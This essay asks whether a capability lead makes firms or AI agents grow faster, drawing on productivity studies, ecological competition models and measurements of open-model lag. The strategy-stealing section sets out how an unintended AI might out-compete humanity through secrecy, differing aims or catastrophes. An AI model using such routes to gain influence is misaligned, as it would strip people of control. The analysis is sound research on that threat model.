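*Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity* (Decker and colleagues, 2020) provides the clearest evidence that efficiency itself brings growth. It found that more productive US plants grow faster than less productive ones, but that a given lead in productivity now brings less extra growth than it once did. An earlier version of the work, cited by Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri, found that the link weakened from the early 2000s, especially among young high-tech firms.

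### Can both groups be right?

Much of the disagreement disappears once we distinguish how much growth rises with productivity (the slope) from how much of the variation in growth productivity explains (the share of variance). Decker and colleagues ask whether more productive plants grow faster, which can be true even if productivity explains little of why firms' growth rates differ. French manufacturers' annual growth rates have a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. Suppose being one standard deviation more productive adds two percentage points of growth a year. Productivity would then explain only about 1% of the variance in growth rates in a given year.

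A weak annual link between productivity and growth can still produce strong selection over a generation if the extra growth lasts. Over 25 years, productivity would contribute 50 points of growth on a log scale, while influences that vary independently from year to year would have a standard deviation of only 100 (20 times the square root of 25). Productivity would then explain 20% of the variance in total growth.

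Averaging over several years should reveal such an effect, because the share of variance should rise with the length of the period, reaching about 4% over four years in this example. But Bottazzi and colleagues' index fell to about 0.04 when they used averages of four or five years, and in about half the industries they could no longer be sure there was a link. In the four-country study, the share was no higher over several years than over one. These tests are limited, since the longest period was only five years and Bottazzi and colleagues' method removes any permanent advantage. Even so, they don't support the idea that a steady lead is compounding unnoticed.

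Dosi and colleagues conjecture that measurement accounts for some of the remaining gap, though testing this would require finer data. An industry in official statistics often contains several markets. In their example from the car industry, a Fiat 500 does not compete with an Audi A4 or a Ferrari. Ferrari may create more value per worker than Fiat without taking any of Fiat's customers. Productivity might still govern growth within each market. This would also explain why changes in productivity matter more than its level, since an improvement at Fiat helps it against other makers of small cars however Fiat compares with Ferrari.

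The share of variance explained is also an unreliable measure when a few firms have extreme results. Yang, Heinrich and colleagues find that both the level and the growth of productivity have heavy tails, meaning extreme values are much more common than a bell curve predicts. A handful of unusual firms can then account for most of the variance. Replacing them with others could change the share explained even if the typical firm responded to productivity as before.

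Demand can also keep a more productive firm from growing faster. A firm that makes something efficiently can't sell more of it than people want, and a less efficient rival may have a better location or brand. Some owners are satisfied with the size of their business and prefer to take the profit rather than expand.

A lack of finance probably also holds back some firms, but it can't be the main reason that productive firms fail to grow. Banks may refuse to lend to a small company even if it is well run. If this were the main obstacle, profits should be a good predictor of growth, because a profitable firm can pay for its own expansion. But profits explain little of firms' growth in Italy and France, and almost none of it among the new US firms.

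Adjustment costs are a more promising explanation for the weakening that Decker and colleagues found. A firm that wants to grow has to recruit and train people, find premises and reorganise its management. It also loses efficiency when its managers have to run the business and expand it at the same time, which economists call the "Penrose effect". A small or temporary lead in productivity may not justify these costs. If these costs alone rise, firms respond less to the same lead.

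### More code, few more releases

AI coding tools offer a more detailed example of how an improvement at one task shrinks before it reaches the customer. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combined records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with data on which AI tools they used between 2022 and 2026. (Demirer also co-wrote the study of OpenRouter and Azure.) It compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one in the same calendar week a year earlier, which reduces the risk that the comparison group was also using AI without the researchers knowing.

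The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types; agents that work alongside the developer; and agents that complete a task on their own. The number of commits (saved batches of changes) rose by 40% with autocomplete, by 140% when agents that work alongside the developer were added, and by 180% with all three. The table shows the combined effect of all three at later stages of software production.

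| What developers produced | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A seventeenfold increase in code thus led to 30% more releases. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025 on Apple's App Store, Google Play and the Chrome Web Store, but has changed little on SourceForge, a site for downloading software. Total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, did not rise on any of the four. A growing share of new apps failed to attract even a modest number of users. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the additional apps are poor or whether people haven't discovered them yet. They cite a similar pattern in books, where language models tripled the number of new releases on Amazon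 between 2022 and 2025 while average quality declined.

These developers chose when to adopt the tools, and some may have done so because they were about to start a busy project. Demirer and colleagues matched developers on their activity over the previous 12 weeks and found no difference in trend before adoption, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. Their data also omit software that companies build for internal use. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), which examined 30 million commits by 160,000 developers, estimates that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the US but has raised online code contributions by only 3.6%. This increase is probably so much smaller than the one Demirer and colleagues found because it describes programmers as a whole rather than the adopters of particular tools.

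### How a bottleneck shrinks a lead

Demirer and colleagues explain the fading with bottlenecks. People still have to review the code, decide what to release and prepare the release, and they have not become faster at the same rate. The ease with which AI output can replace this human effort is called the elasticity of substitution. At zero, extra code is worthless without extra reviewers, and the higher the elasticity, the more easily one can make up for the other. They estimate it at 0.25. For a single stage in which code and human effort start out equally important, this gives:

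software finished = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

If human effort stays at 1, doubling the code produces 21% more finished software, and tripling it produces 24% more. Even unlimited code would produce only 26% more.

The same formula also gives the gap between two competing agents. If one agent doubles a developer's code and another triples it, a developer using the second produces 50% more code than one using the first, but less than 3% more finished software (1.245 / 1.211 = 1.028). A client who pays for finished software therefore has little reason to pay much more for the better agent. If AI systems could also do all the human work in that stage, and the second agent kept its 50% lead in both kinds of work, the client would get 50% more finished software.

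A capability lead could therefore bring almost no extra earnings for a long time, then become valuable quite suddenly when agents take over the last step that people still do. Low returns to capability today are weak evidence that returns will be low after that step is automated. If the final bottleneck is customers' attention, however, automating software production would not remove it.

### Developers' revenue and their models' scores

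AI developers are firms too, so one could test the link between capability and growth by comparing each developer's revenue with its best model's score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Both have risen steeply in recent years, so a chart of one against the other would look like strong support for the claim that capability brings growth.

Any two quantities that rise every year will appear closely related. Suppose developer A's score rises from 140 to 150 while its revenue doubles, and developer B's score rises from 135 to 145 while its revenue triples. Score and revenue rise together at both companies, yet the one with the weaker model grows faster. Comparing developers within the same year, as the firm studies do, removes the shared trend. But it leaves very few companies to compare, and the lead changes hands too often to observe a steady advantage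 for long.

Even a clear relationship between capability and revenue would be hard to interpret. Capability may raise revenue, but revenue also pays for the computing power that trains the next model, so the effect could run in either direction or both. The most recent revenue figures are also unaudited and tend to come from company statements or anonymous sources. Many are annualised by multiplying a recent month's revenue by 12, which makes a fast-growing company look larger than its revenue over the past year would suggest.

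### What changes when competitors can be copied

Some of the obstacles that slow productive firms hardly apply to AI agents. If computing power is available, an agent's owner can start another copy in minutes, without recruiting or training anyone. The new copy is as capable as the first, whereas a growing firm may have to hire less suitable people and stretch its managers. Agents should therefore turn an advantage into growth much faster than firms do, and perhaps grow more from it.

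A firm's ability to expand can matter more than its productivity. *Scalable versus Productive Technologies* finds that total factor productivity rises with revenue for the smallest 90% of firms and then declines sharply among the largest. The largest firms instead have unusually high returns to scale, meaning their output keeps up better when they add more of every input. Differences in technology, including returns to scale, explain about two thirds of the variation in firm size within industries, and productivity explains the rest. Similarly, an AI agent that is easy to run in large numbers might outgrow a more capable one that needs scarce hardware or close supervision.

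If capability determines an agent's size rather than its growth rate, quick copying lets the agent reach its new size in weeks instead of years. To keep growing faster than its rivals after that, it would have to keep improving faster than they do. Using the slope from the four-country study, a firm whose relative productivity rises by 10% every year grows about two percentage points faster than its industry each year. Nobody has measured the equivalent slope for agents, but the firm studies suggest that forecasters should look at how fast an agent's lead is widening as well as how large it is.

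The obstacles that come from customers apply to agents as much as to firms. A better agent may serve a different part of the market from its rivals, as Ferrari does among carmakers. Additional copies of an agent also need more work to do, and they may have to take it from each other.

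## Crowding, niches and coexistence

When there is more work than agents can do, an agent can grow without affecting its rivals. Once work runs short, an agent's success may be hard to predict from how fast it grew without competitors.

In 1988, for example, the biologist Richard Lenski began an experiment in which the bacterium *E. coli* evolves in flasks. The evolved bacteria outnumber their ancestor when the two share a flask. But Kokko (2021), in *The stagnation paradox*, points out that they yield fewer cells than the ancestor when each has a flask to itself, because their cells are larger. Someone who compared cell counts from separate flasks would therefore wrongly expect the ancestor to win in a shared one.

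Kokko also shows that we can infer little about a type's absolute growth from its competitive advantage. Suppose two types start with a million individuals each, and the better one ends up 1.7 times as numerous. The weaker type may have doubled while the better one grew 3.4-fold. Or, if their flask holds only two million, the weaker type may have shrunk to about 741,000 while the better one grew to 1.26 million. In both cases, the better type makes up 63% of the population. But in the full flask, it stops growing once its rival is gone, because each individual can then only replace itself.

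### Growth in a full market

The standard model of crowding is a pair of equations from the 1920s, named after Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra. For two agents with N₁ and N₂ running copies, they are:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ × (1 − (N₁ + α₁₂N₂) / K₁)

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂ × (1 − (N₂ + α₂₁N₁) / K₂)

Here r is an agent's growth rate when there are few copies of any agent, and K is its carrying capacity, the number of copies the market could support if the agent had no rival. The coefficient α₁₂ is the harm one copy of the second agent does to the first, relative to the harm done by one more copy of the first. It is 1 if copies of both agents do the first agent equal harm, and 0 if the second agent doesn't affect the first.

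Suppose an agent called Quick grows at 30% a month when work is plentiful, and the market can support 100 copies of it. Its rival, Thrifty, grows at only 10% a month but costs less to run, so the same market can support 120 copies. They compete for exactly the same jobs, so both values of α are 1. If each starts with one copy, Quick has about 94% of all copies after two years. But Quick stops growing when the market holds 100 copies in total, while Thrifty still covers its costs and keeps growing. Thrifty has as many copies as Quick after about 14 years and 90% of the total after 20. Thrifty would still displace Quick if Quick's early growth rate were doubled.

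An agent can grow from a few copies in a market that its rival has filled if its own carrying capacity exceeds the rival's carrying capacity times α, the harm each rival copy does to it. If both agents meet this condition, they coexist. If only one does, it takes the whole market. If neither does, as might happen when each ties up its customers with exclusive contracts, the one with the head start wins.

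The growth rate r appears in none of these conditions, so with two competitors it mainly sets how quickly they reach the outcome. It matters more when a head start decides the winner, because the faster agent can fill the market first, and when the market keeps expanding. If the market for Quick and Thrifty grew by more than about 32% a year, it would never become crowded enough for Thrifty's lower costs to decide the contest, and Quick would win permanently by filling new space faster. Early growth rates may therefore predict the outcome of competition between AI agents fairly well while demand is booming, but poorly after it levels off.

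In some experiments, the faster grower wins. *Limitation by a shared mutualist promotes coexistence of multiple competing partners* describes two strains of *E. coli* that grew at different rates when alone. When both had plenty of the nutrients they needed, the slower strain lost ground from all five starting frequencies. But the paper also reports that competitors can coexist when both depend on the same partner species, and the strain that was slower alone grew faster when paired with that partner.

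### Surviving on the least

The Lotka–Volterra equations describe how competitors harm each other without specifying what they compete for. The ecologist David Tilman developed a theory that models the resource itself. As a population grows, it uses up the resource until what remains is just enough for births to balance deaths. Burson (2019) defines this level, called R*, as the lowest concentration at which a species can still thrive. If two species need the same resource, the one with the lower R* wins, because it draws the resource down to a level at which the other dies faster than it reproduces.

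Sommer, in *N- and Si-competition in antarctic phytoplankton*, gives the formula:

R* = loss rate × k / (maximum growth rate − loss rate)

In this formula, k is the concentration at which the species grows at half its maximum rate, so a low k helps a species grow when little is available. Suppose species A has a maximum growth rate of 2 a day and a k of 10, while species B has a maximum growth rate of 1 a day and a k of 2. If both have a loss rate of 0.5 a day, A needs a concentration of 3.3 to survive and B needs 2. B therefore wins, although A grows twice as fast when the resource is abundant. If the loss rate is above 0.75 a day, A wins.

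Tilman tested the theory on diatoms, single-celled algae that need silicate to build their shells. He grew four species from Lake Michigan separately, measured how each one's growth depended on silicate and phosphate, and used the results to predict which would win when grown together. As he predicted, *Tabellaria* lost to each of the other three species at every ratio of silicate to phosphate. In a later test, *Fragilaria*, which needs less silicate, invaded established cultures of *Tabellaria*, but *Tabellaria* could not invade cultures of *Fragilaria*. The result was the same when phosphate was scarce, even though measurements had shown no clear difference in how much phosphate the two needed.

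Measurements of species growing alone can therefore predict which one will win, if they include growth under scarcity. Among algae from Lake Constance, the advantage also shifted to faster growers at high loss rates. When phosphorus was scarce, the diatom *Synedra acus* beat every other species at loss rates up to 1.6 per day, but another species won at 2.0.

For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent of R* is the lowest fee at which it can cover its running costs. Based on costs and success rates on the CursorBench programming tasks, an agent running Fable 5 must earn at least $24.57 per completed task to break even, and one running Opus 5 must earn at least $11.76. If customers see the two as interchangeable and agents running Opus 5 push the fee down to $15, an agent running Fable 5 loses money on every task, even though Fable 5 scores slightly higher. A developer could keep Fable 5 running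 at a loss, or sell it for harder jobs that Opus 5 can't do.

### How different rivals have to be

Rivals that need two resources can coexist if each survives on less of a different one. More generally, the ecologist Peter Chesson expressed the condition for coexistence in terms of two quantities:

niche overlap < fitness ratio < 1 / niche overlap

Niche overlap measures how far two competitors depend on the same resources or customers, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The fitness ratio compares how well they compete overall. In the Lotka–Volterra equations, if each competitor harms the other equally, the overlap is α and the fitness ratio is K₁/K₂. With an overlap of 0.8, the two coexist while their fitness ratio lies between 0.8 and 1.25. A 20% advantage gives a ratio of 1.2, so it does not drive the rival out.

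However, it leaves the rival very small. The table shows the better competitor's final share of all copies when both harm each other equally.

| Niche overlap | Share with a 10% advantage | Share with a 20% advantage | Advantage that eliminates the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52% | 55% | None |
| 0.5 | 57% | 64% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 71% | 91% | 25% |
| 0.95 | 100% | 100% | 5.3% |

An agent with a 20% advantage in carrying capacity, which is not the same as a 20% lead on a test, can thus gain almost nothing from it, win most of the market or take all of it, depending on how much its niche overlaps with its rival's. A rival's survival with 9% of the market is little reassurance to someone worried about one agent dominating it. But in a market of fixed size, both agents stop growing once they reach these shares. The better agent remains larger, as more productive firms tend to be, but no longer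 grows faster.

Ecologists often test for coexistence by checking whether each species can increase when it is rare and the other is established. *A native annual forb locally excludes a closely related introduced species* uses this test on two plants in wet and dry soil, and finds that one of them, *Plectritis congesta*, could invade patches of the other in both. *Synergistic cooperation promotes multicellular performance and unicellular free-rider persistence* applies Chesson's condition for coexistence to yeast that grows as single cells or in clumps. One could test AI agents the same way by filling a simulated market with copies of one agent, adding a few copies of another, and then reversing their roles. Vending-Bench Arena gives each competing model one machine, so it can't show how a model does when it is rare.

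The importance of niche overlap varies in practice. *Species interactions constrain adaptation and preserve ecological stability* studied pairs of yeast and bacteria and found that fitness differences explained 48% of the variation in how strongly they coexisted, while niche differences explained 8.5%. It measured fitness as carrying capacity, the population size each species could sustain alone. A measurement made without rivals was therefore quite informative in this case, although it did not capture early growth.

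Chesson's condition describes what happens on average, but random births and deaths can eliminate a type that would otherwise survive. Badali and Zilman (2020) examine this effect in *Effects of niche overlap on coexistence, fixation and invasion*.

### Sixty thousand generations in a flask

Lenski's experiment is the longest test of whether competitive advantages keep growing when conditions stay the same. It began with 12 populations of bacteria descended from a single strain. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population to a fresh flask with a small amount of glucose, which allows about 6.6 generations before the next transfer. They freeze samples every 500 generations so they can later revive ancestors and make them compete with their descendants.

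In these contests, fitness is the evolved population's growth rate divided by its opponent's while they share a flask. Researchers fitted a formula to the results from the first 50,000 generations:

fitness relative to the ancestor = (0.00515 × generations + 1)^0.095

The formula sets no upper limit on fitness, but the gains it predicts shrink from about 46% over the first 10,000 generations to only 1.7% between generations 50,000 and 60,000. *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (Lenski, Wiser and colleagues, 2015) tested the formula with more than 1,100 new contests, using nine of the 12 populations. All nine were still improving. Their average gain between generations 40,000 and 60,000 was 5.1%, compared with 3.9% under the formula and 1.3% under a rival formula with an upper limit.

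*What is adaptation by natural selection?* describes two causes that together produce this pattern. A helpful mutation adds less to bacteria that are already fit, and lineages with different helpful mutations hinder each other. Ascensao, Wetmore and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the local adaptive landscape of a nascent bacterial community*, found direct evidence of the first cause. They disabled nearly every non-essential gene, one at a time, in the ancestor and in bacteria from generation 6,500. The ancestor gained much more from its best changes than its descendants did from theirs.

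As improvement slows, a fixed head start gives a smaller advantage, but the population behind can still be displaced. According to the formula, a population that stays 10,000 generations ahead of another has an advantage of 46% at first, but only 1.7% once the other has reached generation 50,000. If the two competed for exactly the same resources, a 1.7% advantage would still take the leader from half the flask to 99% in about 390 generations, or two months.

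### Doing better when rare

Even so, two competing types have coexisted in one of the 12 flasks for more than 14,000 generations (Mukherjee, Ealy and colleagues, 2023, *Coexisting ecotypes in long-term evolution emerged from interacting trade-offs*). They split around generation 6,000, and researchers call them L and S because they form large and small colonies. L grows about 20% faster than S on glucose. If growth on glucose were all that mattered, L would go from half the flask to 99% in around five days.

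Their explanation combines two trade-offs. L grows quickly on glucose by using a pathway that releases acetate, which bacteria can also eat. Growing quickly on glucose also makes L slower to switch to acetate once the glucose is gone. S switches sooner and eats most of the acetate L released. S gains when L is common because there is plenty of acetate. As S becomes common, acetate becomes scarce and L gains by growing faster on glucose. This is frequency dependence, in which a type's success changes with how common it is.

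Mukherjee and colleagues mixed L and S at ratios of 10 to 1, 1 to 1 and 1 to 10. All three mixtures settled into a stable balance within days. The researchers then added a large amount of acetate, so S no longer needed L to supply it, and L disappeared. L also disappeared when they replaced the glucose with glycerol, on which the bacteria release no acetate and L grew more slowly than S. So the coexistence depended on the food supply.

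In the simulations, two types often coexisted, but adding a distinct third always eliminated one of the three. All 10,000 runs of simulated evolution, from different starting points, converged on the same pair of growth rates, one close to the maximum possible and the other lower. The trade-offs prevented further improvement from producing a single type that was best at everything.

Such splits are common. Ascensao and colleagues cite genetic evidence that nine of Lenski's 12 populations evolved two lineages that coexisted for tens of thousands of generations. *Can You Sequence Ecology?* describes separate experiments in which all ten *E. coli* populations, fed both glucose and acetate, split into types that could each invade the other.

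But coexistence can end. In another of Lenski's flasks, some bacteria evolved the ability to eat citrate, which had been in the medium from the start. *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* reports that the bacteria without this ability survived alongside them for more than 10,000 generations, partly by eating substances the citrate eaters released, and then died out.

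Frequency dependence makes it risky to extrapolate from a measured growth advantage. Suppose a better AI agent grows eight percentage points a month faster than its rival when it is rare, and loses one point of that advantage for every ten points of market share it gains. Its advantage is five points at a 30% share and zero at 80%, so its share never passes 80%. A forecaster who measured the advantage at a 30% share and assumed it would last would predict a 99% share nine years later.

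By-products could also create this kind of balance among AI agents. If an agent writes code very quickly, someone has to review that code, so the more it writes, the more work there is for a slower agent that is good at reviewing. The slower agent would lose this niche if the fast one could review code as cheaply and as well. AI agents probably don't face trade-offs as firm as those of bacteria, because developers can often improve several abilities at once. The most likely exception is the trade-off between cost and quality, since thorough reasoning takes more computing power.

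### Seven small models and one resource

Shared resources can also make an AI agent's best choice depend on what the others do. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied this with seven agents that repeatedly decided whether to use a resource with room for between one and six of them. For example, each agent could control an electric car and decide whether to drive it to a charging station.

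Each agent had a small language model that received the number of agents that had tried to use the resource in each recent round. The model predicted the next number, and a program used this to calculate the chance that demand would stay within capacity. Some agents tended to follow this forecast and others to do the opposite. If the forecast gave a 70% chance of enough room, a complete follower tried to use the resource with 70% probability and a complete opposer with 30%.

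| Agent's choice | Demand within capacity | Overload |
|---|---|---|
| Try to use the resource | +1 | −1 |
| Hold back | −1 | +1 |

Johnson compared five kinds of population. In the simplest, each agent decided independently at random whether to try, with a probability equal to the capacity divided by the number of agents. In the most sophisticated, agents used different models, learned from their scores and formed groups with similar agents. When the capacity was less than about half the number of agents, the random choices caused the least overload. Above about half, the sophisticated populations did best and almost eliminated overload. Johnson found a similar crossover with 11 and 15 agents.

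He explains the crossover by the size of the groups. The seven agents usually divided into three that followed their forecasts, three that opposed them and one on its own. Three agents acting together overload a resource with room for two but fit easily into one with room for four. With 15 agents and room for six, forming groups kept the agents from all acting together. This reduced overload by 11.9 percentage points compared with learning alone, but with room for ten, forming groups increased overload by 8.9 points.

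The random agents had an advantage, however, because their chance of trying was set to match the capacity. With seven agents and room for one, each tries one time in seven, which works out to overload in about 26% of rounds. The sophisticated population overloaded the resource in 91.5% of rounds, but its followers still "won" 84.2% of the time. Johnson describes this as some individuals profiting while the system fails.

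The agents earned most of those wins by not using the resource. With room for only one agent, using the resource wins only when there is no overload, which was the case in 8.5% of rounds. At least 75.7 percentage points of the 84.2% must therefore come from holding back while others caused an overload. If the resource were computing power that the agents needed to grow, the winners would have gained almost none of it. The symmetrical reward suits situations where waiting is as valuable as being served, which is rarely true for a car with an empty battery.

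The models were also tiny, with 124 to 410 million parameters, and only predicted numbers. Johnson defends this choice by arguing that devices such as cars may run models of this size without a reliable internet connection. "Intelligence" in his title means more varied models, learning and awareness of groups, and he did not compare weaker models with stronger ones. An external program handled the grouping, so it's unclear whether agents would form such groups by themselves.

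To support the claim that larger models do worse, Johnson relies on *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), in which four agents shared a resource with room for two. Larger models, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5, overloaded it in 72.5% of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8%. Random choices would overload it in 31.25%. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the two sets of runs may have differed in other ways, including the personalities assigned to the agents, and they report no significance test for the difference in overload rates. Personality had a large effect. With three large models and room for one, agents told to be cautious overloaded the resource in 25% of rounds, and agents told to be optimistic did so in 89%.

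The 72.5% figure is also hard to reconcile with another of their results. An overload needs at least three of the four agents to try, so at that rate the average agent would contribute to an overload in at least 54% of rounds. Yet they place 19 of 20 large-model agents from four-agent experiments in a group of 42 that contributed to overloads in an average of 20.6% of rounds. Even if the other 23 never contributed to one, the 19 could average at most 46%. Unless the figures come from different runs, one of them must be wrong. The evidence that more capable agents manage shared resources worse is therefore weak.

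### When similar models crowd each other

Agents that run on similar models can get in each other's way by requesting the same resources or by making their requests at the same time. Mori and Johnson suggest that the models in their study synchronised their demand because they drew similar conclusions from the same recent history. If four agents each independently request a resource half the time, and it has room for two, they overload it in 31% of rounds. If all four always made the same choice, they would overload it in half of the rounds, although average demand would be the same. A random delay before each request would reduce this problem without making any agent more capable.

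Niche overlap depends on how much agents rely on the same customers and resources, so two agents can run on the same model and still overlap little. Their overlap would be high if their owners gave them similar tools, instructions and data, and offered them to the same customers at similar prices. They would then succeed and fail at the same jobs, so either could take any of the other's work. They might also compete for the same hardware or, if the model is closed, for its developer's limited capacity.

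Two agents running on identical weights would overlap little in the work they compete for if one had a licence to handle medical records and the other had years of a shipping company's private data. Agents on different models can overlap almost completely when a job is easy. Few translation customers need a frontier model, for example, so many models compete for that work and the cheapest to run has the advantage. In difficult programming, a frontier model competes mainly with other frontier models.

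Johnson reports that his agents grouped by disposition rather than by model family, since one of the two OPT models joined the Pythia models. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because he chose the starting dispositions. He made the GPT-2 models followers and the Pythia models opposers, and he started that OPT model closer to the opposing end. The result still illustrates that how an owner sets up an agent can matter more than which model it runs on.

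Small leads matter most between agents with nearly identical niches. At a niche overlap of 0.95, a 6% advantage in carrying capacity is enough to eliminate a rival, while at 0.5 a rival can survive a 90% advantage. An owner whose agent has fallen slightly behind may therefore gain more by finding it different customers than by improving it enough to catch up.

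## How copying erodes a lead

An owner whose agent has fallen behind can also copy the leader. Suppose one agent grows ten percentage points a month faster than another, and copying halves this advantage every four months. The advantage is five points after four months, 2.5 points after eight, and so on towards zero. The log of the ratio between the two agents rises at a speed equal to whatever advantage remains, so the leader's total gain is the area under a curve that halves every four months. That area is the starting height times the halving time, divided by the natural logarithm of 2 (0.693):

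total rise in log ratio = 0.10 × 4 / 0.693 = 0.577

The leader gains as much as if it had kept the full ten points for 5.8 months and then lost them all at once. The ratio of its resources to its rival's rises by a factor of e^0.577, or 1.78, and then stops rising. The table compares this with a lead that never fades, for two agents that start out equal.

| Months | Ratio with a fading lead | Ratio with a steady lead | Leader's share, fading | Leader's share, steady |
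|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.33 | 1.49 | 57% | 60% |
| 12 | 1.66 | 3.32 | 62% | 77% |
| 24 | 1.76 | 11.0 | 64% | 92% |
| 60 | 1.78 | 403 | 64% | 99.8% |

The speed of copying matters as much as the size of the lead. A five-point advantage that halves every eight months produces the same ratio of 1.78. A ten-point advantage would have to take about 15 months to halve for the leader to end up with 90% of the combined resources.

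A leader that keeps making new advances can escape this limit. If it makes one ten-point advance a year, and rivals copy each one as fast as they copied the first, its growth advantage averages 4.8 points a month. Each advance then multiplies the ratio by 1.78, so ten multiply it by about 320. But if the two agents take turns making the advances, the gains cancel out.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

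How far copying can erode a lead depends on whether the follower can do everything the leader does. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, framed the strategy-stealing assumption for a contest between humanity and an AI whose aims nobody intended. The assumption is that for any strategy the AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could use a matching one to gain about as much influence, and could decide later what to do with it.

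The argument that this would protect people comes from the researcher Jessica Taylor. Suppose people and the AI systems that serve them control 99% of the world's resources, and the unintended AI controls 1%. They divide into 99 groups with 1% each, and every group copies the AI's strategy. If the total influence is fixed and the contest treats all 100 players alike, each player can expect 1% of the influence, so people can expect to keep their 99%. In the replicator equation, all 100 players then grow at the average rate, so no share changes.

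Taylor's proofs are narrower than this argument. One theorem applies only to a very specific type of game. The other requires a coalition of a certain size that knows the other players' strategies in advance. The term "strategy stealing" comes from board games, where it refers to a different proof. If a game is symmetrical and an extra move never hurts, the second player can't have a guaranteed win, because the first player could use the same strategy. None of these results shows that people could match an AI in practice.

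Christiano offered the assumption as a premise for other arguments, without claiming that it holds, and listed 11 ways it might fail. The table groups the main problems that he and his critics raise.

| Why people might lose share | What differs between the sides |
|---|---|
| Keeping an AI safe, for instance by having people approve its actions, may make it less effective | Capability |
| People quarrel and follow laws and customs, so they may fail to carry out a plan together | Capability |
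| People may care less about the distant future, or hand resources to an AI that doesn't share their goals | Aims |
| People can't copy a strategy that they don't know about or don't understand | Secrecy |
| Wars, pandemics and food shortages harm people far more than they harm an AI | Destruction |

So the AI could gain share without being more capable. Two commercial agents whose owners both want profit have similar aims, so capability and secrecy are the main obstacles to copying between them, unless one attacks the other.

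Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI safety, raised perhaps the hardest objection. An AI that defers to its user is limited by the user's mistakes, unlike an AI that answers to nobody. For example, the user may never approve a complex strategy because they don't understand it. Christiano replied that users needn't choose the strategy, because they can ask an AI to make money while keeping them in control, and judge its plans with help from other AI systems. Dai found this hard to reconcile with Christiano's earlier writing, which described AIs with much narrower tasks, such as scheduling an appointment. Christiano said those designs were for a step in training, not for the AI that people would eventually use. His proposal still requires people to judge plans they could not have devised, and how to do that is an unsolved research problem.

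Dai and Christiano also disagree about how much people would lose from a difference in aims. Christiano expects that if people care less about the distant future, the AI would gain a one-time advantage but the rest of the contest would be unchanged. This is compatible with Ramsey's result, in which the most patient owners end up with nearly everything, if some people are as patient as the AI. Suppose half of people's 99% belongs to people who gradually spend it all, and the other half to people who save at the same rate as the AI. The savers keep pace, so people's share of what remains falls to 98% (49.5 / 50.5) and stays there. Dai answers that even a one-time loss could be a large part of the future's value. If the patient savers owned only a hundredth of people's resources, people's share would fall to about half.

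Another critic accepts almost all of Christiano's exceptions and concludes that the assumption is too far from true to be worth studying. The critic may be right about a contest between humanity and a hostile AI. But copying works much better among companies that build similar products with similar methods, and we can measure how long it takes.

### How far behind the followers are

Open models are the best-measured case. Three analyses estimate how many months they lag behind closed models. In May 2026, Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI used the organisation's Capabilities Index. For each day since January, they took the best open model and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better than it. *How far behind are open models* used 17 benchmarks and measured the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open model doing so. *How Far Behind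 the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July, compares models on hacking tasks.

| Test | Lag of open models | Earlier lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 months | 3 months (2023 to October 2025) |
| Nine public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months | Smallest around January 2025 |
| Eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months | Smallest around January 2025 |
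| AISI's cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months | 6 to 10 months (most of 2025) |

The four-month estimate relies on a lenient test. Edwards and Emberson count an open model as having caught up if it beats the older leader in at least 5% of their resampled data. When they instead require its score to be higher, the lag rises to six months. The average gap was eight index points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart, so a lag of six months or more seems more accurate.

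Private benchmarks are probably more informative than public ones, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. But researchers often run open models through outside hosts to keep private questions secret, and a faulty host can lower a model's score. *How far behind are open models* suggests, explicitly as speculation, that the gap between open and closed models is even larger in real work than on private tests, because the big closed developers have more varied data and more feedback from business customers.

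It is also unclear whether the lag is growing. It has grown on general benchmarks and shrunk on cyber tasks, but the cyber result, from AISI, rests mainly on two recent models. One of them, GLM-5.2 from June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February on short tasks and Opus 4.5 from the previous November on a long simulated attack. AISI warns against applying the cyber result to other abilities. It also can't predict whether open models will match the unusually large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

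Forecasts about particular rivals can go out of date within weeks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that ten weeks later the Chinese developer Moonshot released a model that rivalled Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 on key benchmarks. The release shows how quickly a visible lead can shrink, though it doesn't refute Amodei, who was talking about hacking rather than benchmarks in general.

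Even so, a follower can keep matching the leader's old models without ever matching its current one. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from four months to 14. If the best model improves steadily, a rival with a constant lag stays the same distance behind in capability. Suppose every four months of progress raises an agent's monthly growth rate by one percentage point. A rival four months behind then always grows one percentage point a month slower, and if the two started equal, the leader has 1.82 times as much after five years. The ratio keeps rising until both reach the point where better models no longer bring faster growth, for instance because customers need nothing better. The rival reaches that point four months after the leader.

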